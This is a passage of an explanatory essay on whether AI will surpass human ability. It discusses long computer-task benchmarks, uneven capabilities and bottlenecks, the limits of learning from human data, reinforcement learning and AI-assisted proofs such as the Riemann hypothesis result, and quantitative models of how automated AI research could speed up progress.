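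The results are much lower on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. In one task, an agent must submit an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide to an old website, find the correct amount in a pile of receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and look up employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. During development, two people worked through each task from start to finish.

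The grader checks about 27 points per task, and the strict score counts a task only if every point is correct. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The same model had scored 83.5% on an older version with much shorter tasks, so it could evidently use a computer. Agents failed because they forgot a condition, missed a message, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

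Scores have risen since then. The top run on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, by Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, completed 44.33% of the tasks and earned 77.67% of the partial credit. Another run of the same model at the same effort level completed only 31.43%. Steel.dev, which compiles results from several sources, warns that the tasks and grading changed between the June and August versions, so part of the rise may come from those changes. Vellum reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, three of its models scored between 36.1% and 41.7% on the August tasks.

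Even within one test, AI is less reliable than people but faster. On the tasks it didn't complete, the top Opus 5 run earned about 60% of the credit, and an accounts department would send back an expense claim that was 60% right. But OpenAI estimates that its GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task for a partial score of 72.6%, which is less than half the time a skilled person takes on the median task.

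Low scores elsewhere are harder to interpret. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets but gives no human score, so it is unclear whether a typical accountant would do better.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls this unevenness the "jagged frontier". In an interview on the Sana Labs website, the interviewer remarked that models could win olympiad gold only weeks after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the Rs in "strawberry". Mollick replied that the pattern keeps changing. He had described the best models of April 2025 as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick used the same phrase for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Models had become much more capable in those 19 months, but they were still uneven.

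### When the weakest ability holds back the rest

A firm can't hand its expense claims to an agent that gets most of them wrong, however good it is at mathematics. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) calls such weaknesses bottlenecks. An AI that fails at one critical step can't automate the whole job, so an uneven AI might remain less useful than a person for a long time.

This objection also weakens the worked example. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, one for each ability. When the tenth ability has just reached human level, the AI needs

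$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{512} \approx 2 \text{ hours}.$$

The AI is 512 times as fast as a human at one part of the job but only five times as fast at the whole job. It spends half its time on the part that uses its weakest ability, so the job would still take an hour even if the other nine parts took no time.

Unreliable steps can do more damage than slow ones. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of 27 steps right 97.5% of the time will complete the whole job only about half the time. At 99.75% per step, it will complete about 93% of jobs. Real errors often cluster, because an agent that misreads the instructions will get several steps wrong. But the calculation shows how an agent can improve for years without being trustworthy and then become dependable quite quickly.

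Mollick makes a similar point with the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of a "reverse salient", the one lagging part that holds back a whole system. Once someone fixes it, the rest of the system can move ahead. Weak abilities sometimes improve abruptly. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the robot-control test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A bottleneck can therefore delay the point at which AI becomes more useful than people and make the change more sudden when it comes.

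In the meantime, an uneven AI's usefulness depends largely on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a clerk's tasks take 96 minutes each, and an AI completes 44% of them correctly. The clerk checks every result and redoes the failures from the beginning. If a check takes five minutes, the clerk spends an average of 59 minutes per task. If it takes 45 minutes, the average is 99 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the AI.

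The objection therefore applies to work where every step has to succeed and checking takes nearly as long as doing the job. Managing a building project and treating a patient over several months are both like this. Some bottlenecks, such as the clinical trials and drug approval that Mollick mentions, don't depend on the AI's abilities. Others might be permanent, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI work differently. In that case AI would never match us at everything, but its other abilities could still far exceed ours.

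The objection is much weaker where a computer can easily check the answer, as with a formal proof, or where one success in many attempts is enough. An AI that finds a way into a bank's computers once in a hundred tries is very useful to a thief, even if it can't do routine office work. Yampolskiy therefore argues that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, only better than people in a few strategic areas. AI research includes some work that meets these conditions and some that doesn't, and people still have to help with parts of it.

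## Whether learning from human data holds AI at human level

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. The best argument that AI will level off near human ability is that a model that learns from people should end up about as good as they are.

### The argument for a plateau

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token in human text.
2. The model gets the best possible training score when its predictions match what people write, mistakes included.
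3. Training therefore stops improving the model once it writes as people do.
4. So the model ends up about as capable as the people it learned from.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose $k$ experts answer questions, each equally likely to answer any given one, and a model learns to give their answers in exactly the proportions they do. If $R$ is the average score, then

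$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts is only as good as their average, so it never beats the best of them. For example, if one expert scores 60% and another scores 80%, the model scores 70%.

The proof is correct, but it relies on three assumptions that can fail in practice: that the experts saw only what the model sees, that the model gives answers in the proportions it learned, and that it learns from nothing else.

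### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks whether predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to multiply, but a model predicting what follows "8,633 =" has to find the factors, which could take up to 24 trial divisions. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product.

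Predicting a scientific paper can also be harder than writing it. A metallurgist who writes that a new alloy melted at 412 °C has read the number off an instrument. To predict that number from the earlier parts of the paper, a model would have to work out how the alloy behaves. If the metallurgist could do that, she might not have needed the experiment. A model that perfectly predicted a metallurgy journal would know more about metals than the journal's contributors.

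This shows that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but not that training on it will take a model past that level. Critics of Yudkowsky's essay accepted the point about the ceiling and objected to what he inferred from it. Training also gives a model only a weak incentive to learn metallurgy. It scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so raising the probability of the correct melting point from 10% to 50% saves 2.3 bits. If learning the journal's style saved a thousandth of a bit per token, it would save 8 bits over a paper of 8,000 tokens.

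Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that "next-token predictor" describes what a model does in training, not what kind of mind results. A human brain can likewise be described as predicting its next sensations, yet people still learn algebra. This is a good reason not to infer a limit on AI's abilities from the label alone.

A model might also have an ability without using it. If the text so far is a weak student's exam paper, the best prediction of the next line may be a wrong answer, even if the model could work out the right one. Developers therefore need ways to get a model to give the best answers it can, and to teach it answers that no text contains.

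### Averaging out errors

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%.$$

With eleven such advisers, the majority is right about 92% of the time, although no member of the group does better than 70%.

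A language model can reproduce this kind of vote without an explicit count, because it learns from many authors and gives the highest probability to the answer most of them would give. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something else. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer with the probability it predicts, and the proof above applies. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always picks the most likely answer.

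Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three small models on games from the website Lichess, one using only players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The models saw the moves and results as text, but never the rules or a board. Zhang and colleagues then rated the models by playing them against three levels of Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on the two weaker groups reached ratings of around 1,500. At that rating, the first model should score over 90% against the best players it learned from. Consistent with the proof, it did not beat them at a temperature of 1. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and since different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually sound.

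The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues think the games it learned from were not varied enough, and found that the moves in them were more alike. A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. If all the advisers have the same misconception on 20% of questions and are each right 87.5% of the time on the rest, each is right 70% of the time overall. The majority still can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many advisers vote.

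Averaging helped most where the players were weak and did nothing for the strongest group, which is where AI would need gains to pass the best humans. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

A model can gain more by combining specialists. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing errors from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". Skill selection means using the best source for each question. Suppose ten specialists take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Each knows every answer in their own field, which makes up a tenth of the test, and guesses on the rest, so each scores 32.5% on average. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so on average the right option gets 32.5% of the answers and each wrong option gets 22.5%.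 A model that learned these proportions and always picked the most common answer would score 100%.

Generalisation means answering questions that no single source could. One paper might report that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that a parasite needs that enzyme to survive. A model that learned from both could suggest the drug as a treatment, even if neither author had heard of the other's work. Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts and again found that varied data helped.

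### Learning from outcomes

A model can also learn from whether its own attempts succeed, so nobody has to know beforehand how to succeed. This is called reinforcement learning, and its classic demonstration was in board games.

The AlphaGo program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and began by playing at random. In each position, a search looked several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the neural network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the move the search had found and to predict who would win. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

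DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better but played worse, so a program that learns from winning and losing can become stronger without playing more like a human.

Language models can learn in a similar way on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer cheaply and reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the method, which in a common version works like this:

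1. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from text and gives it a problem, such as a piece of code to write.
2. The model makes several attempts, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct, for example if the code passes its tests, and 0 if it isn't.
4. The computer compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for that problem, $\bar r$, to get $A_i = r_i - \bar r$.
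5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next problem.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The model is rewarded for reaching a correct answer, even if a person would have reached it differently. Someone still has to supply the answer to a numerical problem, but a formal proof can be checked even if nobody has proved the theorem before.

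### Does the training add ability?

The method can only reinforce something the model has already done. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. The training may therefore only make a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

To test this, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem before and after the training. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. For a model with a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, the chance of solving it is

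$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Consider an invented test with two problems. Before training, a model solves one of them in 2% of attempts and the other in 1%. Training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero. Its average scores would be:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after, given 128 attempts at each. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and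 found at least one attempt with sound reasoning on 24 of them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting ability if the training follows a curriculum. A model that solves a hard problem once in a million attempts will almost never solve it in a set of 16, so it has almost no successes to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to one in 50, more than a quarter of those sets will include a success, and the model can start to learn from the hard problem too.

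The distinction between adding ability and drawing out existing ability also matters less in long tasks. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one proof in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete about 13% of them. The model could already do each step most of the time, but before the training it had no practical chance of finishing the proof.

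Yue and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence about modest training runs on fairly short problems, but they only weakly support a general limit. Yue and colleagues call for larger-scale training and for models that interact with an environment over many turns. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case against a general limit, because it started from random moves and had hardly any skill for training to draw out.

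### Proofs that nobody had written

A new theorem is a good test of the plateau argument, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. But people have to check that the proof is both correct and new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the person who maintains the problem list didn't know about.

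The claims made in 2026 are much stronger. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI announced a solution to Erdős's unit distance problem in May. In September, it claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

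People disagree about how much of the Navier–Stokes result was new. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, said OpenAI had used the same route as they had, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI denies this.

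OpenAI also provided a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that this version does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. A successful check of the code therefore doesn't show that the written argument is right.

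In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Understanding AI counts 706, while Torres cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377. Quanta reported that most had come from a single prompt. According to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, nobody had run the recommended tests on many of the Lean proofs among these results as of 12 November.

The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a written paper.

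The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that in his own checks all 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter version also passed independent checks, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

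Understanding the proof will take longer. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still depends on thirteen statements that he has not proved in ordinary mathematical terms. On 1 December, the Czech site Root.cz reported in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* that nobody had found a fundamental error, but that longer written accounts had not had a full independent review. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

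On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, also with heavy use of AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) considered its general strategy clear but the written proof unfinished. The proof has a Lean version too, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

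The Riemann proof was joint work by an expert, Alpöge, and an AI, Claude, so it doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's October results probably needed much less guidance, but people have checked them less thoroughly.

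The proof also draws on a great deal of existing number theory, but human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and they had been trying to prove this hypothesis for 167 years. Even if the AI only recombined what people had written, a model only about as good as those people would be unlikely to find steps that all of them had missed.

### Does this work only where answers are easy to check?

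In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman at formal mathematics, but he expects this kind of superintelligence only in "highly verifiable domains". In domains such as chess, formal proofs and parts of programming, machines can generate unlimited training data and check it almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. He doubts that superhuman mathematics will bring superhuman judgement elsewhere.

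When a model is rarely right, even a fairly accurate checker can reward mostly mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1% of hard questions correctly, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 10 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the rewards go to mistakes. If the checker instead accepts only one in a million of the wrong answers, nearly every reward goes to a correct one. Harder questions therefore need a better checker, but in fields such as business strategy, even experts often can't tell a brilliant answer from a plausible one.

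Evidence from tasks whose results are harder to check mostly fits Naam's view. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over champion debaters once it had to write at roughly their length and speed. In forecasting, the best systems are only about as good as the best people.

But Naam's definition is too narrow. AlphaFold surpassed people at predicting protein shapes even though it couldn't generate unlimited data or check its predictions in software. It learned from shapes that people had measured in laboratory experiments, so their own ability to predict shapes didn't limit it. The same approach could work wherever there are enough recorded outcomes, for example in predicting which loans borrowers will repay.

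People can also make more kinds of work checkable. For example, they can build a simulated office with fake receipts and a program that grades the finished expense claim, so that a model can practise clerical work. Each new kind of task takes effort to simulate, and the simulation may leave out complications of real work, such as a colleague changing her mind.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Yudkowsky and Naam agree that testing is important, but Yudkowsky expects testable work to be enough to make AI dangerous. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

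Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that in physics, an experiment has to decide between theories that are equally consistent on paper. A model could propose a thousand such theories in an afternoon, but if testing each one requires a new particle accelerator, the model will get very few rewards to learn from.

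## How automating AI research could speed up progress

Much of the work of improving AI is testable. For example, a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. If AI systems become good at this work, they could help build systems that are even better at it.

I. J. Good, who described the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, gave the classic argument for expecting this:

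1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again, and so on.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first three steps of his argument are hard to dispute, because they only spell out his definition. The fourth needs more support. If the problem were hard enough, a machine could be a far better designer than any person and still take 50 years to improve on its own design. Good also assumed more than he needed to, because a machine that was bad at law and poetry could still start the process if it was good at AI research.

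This process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, is usually called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole laboratory of AI agents, people and computers, rather than the single self-rewriting program the name suggests.

According to a note by two researchers at METR (2026), some people use the term for any help AI gives with AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes testing whether each new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. An AI that writes all of a company's code doesn't pass if the model it helps build is no better at research than the AI itself.

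### What automating each step would change

An AI research project usually starts with an idea, which someone then tests by writing code and running an experiment before interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. Coding has been the first of these steps to change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote their own code, later copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Other tasks may take longer to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

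The same article describes an experiment that covered most of these steps. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, had spent months reducing a small chatbot's training time to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days and to 1 hour 39 minutes after five more. The agent found better starting values for the training run and discovered that the model's attention mechanism wasn't focused enough. None of its changes was very original, but Karpathy had missed them. Karpathy still chose the goal, and the gains were slowing by the end of the week.

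To see what automating more of the steps would do, suppose a research project takes ten weeks: one for the idea, three for the code, three for the experiments, two for interpreting the results and one for choosing a direction. AI makes each step it automates ten times as fast, except the experiments, which still take three weeks because they depend on the computers.

| Steps that AI takes over | Weeks | Speed-up |
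| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 7.3 | 1.4 times |
| Code and interpretation | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| Code, interpretation and ideas | 4.6 | 2.2 times |
| Everything | 3.7 | 2.7 times |

Automating the choice of direction matters more than it appears from the table, which counts only the time per project and not the number of projects. If a person has to spend a week choosing the direction of each project, a company with 100 such people can't start more than 100 projects a week. If AI makes the choice, the number of projects depends on how many AI researchers the company's computers can run. Better software lets the same computers run more of them, so research that improves the software also increases the amount of research the company can do. This can't happen with human staff, because a faster algorithm doesn't increase their number.

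### The simplest model

If AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the research those computers can do. Let $r$ be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research anyone has done so far.

To double efficiency once, the company has to multiply its cumulative effort by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, but the company has twice as much AI labour to do it. If $T_n$ is the time the $n$th doubling takes, then

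$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | about 510 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | about 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Progress slows down when $r$ is below 1, stays steady when it equals 1, and speeds up when it is above 1.

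Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. Even when $r$ is 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, but progress speeds up because the workforce grows by 100%. A fixed team of people would slow down in all three cases because each doubling would take more work.

When $r$ is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the total time for all of them, however many there are, comes to

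$$\frac{6}{1 - 0.707} \approx 20.5 \text{ months}.$$

Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely efficient software in under two years. That can't happen, so progress must hit some limit first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares such infinities to those in physics, where they are a sign that a model has left something out. The model could still be accurate for most of that period. If software stopped improving after ten doublings, it would have followed the model's curve until a few weeks before the predicted date of infinite efficiency.

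### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that $r$ could well be high enough for progress to speed up. Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned that argument into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought. They start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers went with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency, and adjust it for a future in which AI does the research and compute stays fixed.

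| Starting point and adjustments | $r$ |
| --- | --- |
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is only just above 1, and it depends on some rough choices. In the second row, Davidson and Houlden double the estimate as a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout would make the last row about 1.0, and using 2.5 would make it about 1.5. They give a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with roughly a 60% chance that $r$ is above 1, so we can't yet tell which row of the earlier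 table we are in.

Their model also includes something the simple one leaves out. Twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a factor $p$:

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\,p(1/r - 1)}.$$

The simple model has $p = 1$, while their middle assumptions imply $p = 0.3$. With $r = 2$, each doubling would then take 90% as long as the last instead of 71%, and the doublings would add up to about five years instead of 20 months. With $r = 1.2$, each would take 97% as long as the last, a speedup people might not notice at first.

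Davidson and Houlden nevertheless expect a dramatic change, because they start with a sudden increase in labour. They imagine an AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies the amount of thinking by 900. Software progress speeds up by much less than 900 times because compute stays the same. Five AI researchers' estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. For software progress, Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is a speed-up of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

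If we put their middle values into their procedure and assume that software efficiency can double at most 40 more times, it doubles about 25 times in the first year. At the recent pace, that would take about six years. The pace starts high because of the initial jump in labour, rises at most about 15% above that starting level, and then falls as the software approaches its limit. With these values, nearly all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump in labour and very little comes from the feedback loop.

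We can therefore be more confident that automated research would speed up progress than that it would cause an explosion. An eightfold jump would matter even if $r$ were 0.9 and progress slowed down afterwards. But the jump is unlikely to be so sudden because, as Davidson and Houlden note, weaker AI systems will probably find many of the easy improvements before AI can fully replace human researchers.

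Across the full range of their assumptions, they estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers, and their scenario has no pauses for safety checks or legal review.

### How far better software could take AI

Whether AI would end up far beyond people depends as much on how far software can improve as on $r$. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations while a person grows up and learns. If the first AI able to replace researchers takes $10^{28}$ operations to train, its training will be 10,000 times less efficient than ours.

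Davidson and Houlden think human learning is also well short of the best possible. A person who takes in one piece of information a second for 30 years receives about a billion pieces, and the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses. By the standards of language models, that is far too little data for a network of that size. People also spend most of their time on things other than their profession. After including these and other possible gains, they put the limit on efficiency between a million and $10^{16}$ times that of the first AI researcher. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. The comparison with the brain is also uncertain because estimates of how much the brain computes are uncertain.

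To illustrate the lower end, they use a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A million times more effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy would also be more capable, and its lead over the best human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a typical one at a leading AI company. If that guess is even roughly right, better software could produce superintelligence on computers that were already running human-level researchers.

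### Can more thinking replace more compute?

An AI company with a million researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a public model, and the rest on final training runs.

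Extra researchers are still useful on a fixed amount of compute if they can design better experiments or predict some of the results. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. A standard formula for research output $R$ from labour $L$ and compute $C$, giving the two equal weight, is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

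Suppose the workforce grows 900-fold and compute doesn't grow at all. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, research output only doubles, and adding more researchers could not raise it further. If $\sigma$ is 1, output rises 30-fold (the formula then becomes $\sqrt{LC}$). If $\sigma$ is 2, it rises 240-fold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this number using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their basic model, they found that labour and compute are substitutes ($\sigma$ above 1). With a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI systems, they found that the two are complements ($\sigma$ below 1). Size matters because a company that gets ten times as much compute, but now has to test its ideas on AI systems that need ten times as much to train, can't run any more experiments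 than before.

So we can't tell from the best available data whether a huge AI workforce would double the pace of research or multiply it by hundreds. Davidson and Houlden assume a $\sigma$ of exactly 1. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that progress doesn't depend heavily on compute, but the researchers were only imagining the cut, and a real one might slow them more than they expect.

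Some improvements may also need larger training runs to have much effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms for the main stage of training raised efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If most future improvements work like this, an AI could devise excellent training methods and still have to wait for larger machines to use them. But researchers may have found methods suited to large machines mainly because they kept getting larger machines. If their hardware were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on it.

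Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which more capable models bring in money that pays for more compute and data. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chip factories and data centres. Local opposition also gets in the way of construction. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after people nearby objected. Paying customers also use some of the compute that would otherwise go to research, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Hindustan Times.

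### Waiting for the next model

In the $r = 2$ example, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes about eight days. A company that needs three months to train a new model can't keep to that schedule.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time", and he thinks most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. He shows that capability can't rise to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Larger improvements in each generation aren't enough, because a company that released a new model every three months would still have only four generations in a year.

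This rules out the most extreme version of the explosion but still allows very fast progress. If each of those four generations were ten times as efficient as the last, software would improve 10,000-fold in a year. Developers can also shorten the wait by using more efficient training methods, since a method that is twice as efficient reaches the same level in half the time. Some improvements, such as giving a model better tools, don't require a new training run.

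### Improvements that run out

AI may speed up some parts of AI research and hardly help with others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can only pick the low-hanging fruit. The first week's harvest might be very large, but it would be a poor guide to the second week's because the robot would have fewer low apples left to pick.

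Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes the first 1,000 times cheaper but can't improve the second. The total cost then falls by almost half, and it couldn't fall by more than half even if the first process became free. Other gains also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

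The spurt could continue if AI can start work on the second process too, and by the time it has done all it can for the first, it may have become capable enough to do so. The January 2026 report from Toner's think tank, quoted by Hindustan Times, describes a scenario in which the boost to research rises from tenfold to a hundredfold and then a thousandfold as AI takes over a larger share, and the faster pace soon overcomes the remaining bottlenecks. A thousandfold boost would require people to do at most 0.1% of the work at their old speed, because if they still did 10%, research couldn't go more than ten times as fast.

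### Earlier loops that didn't run away

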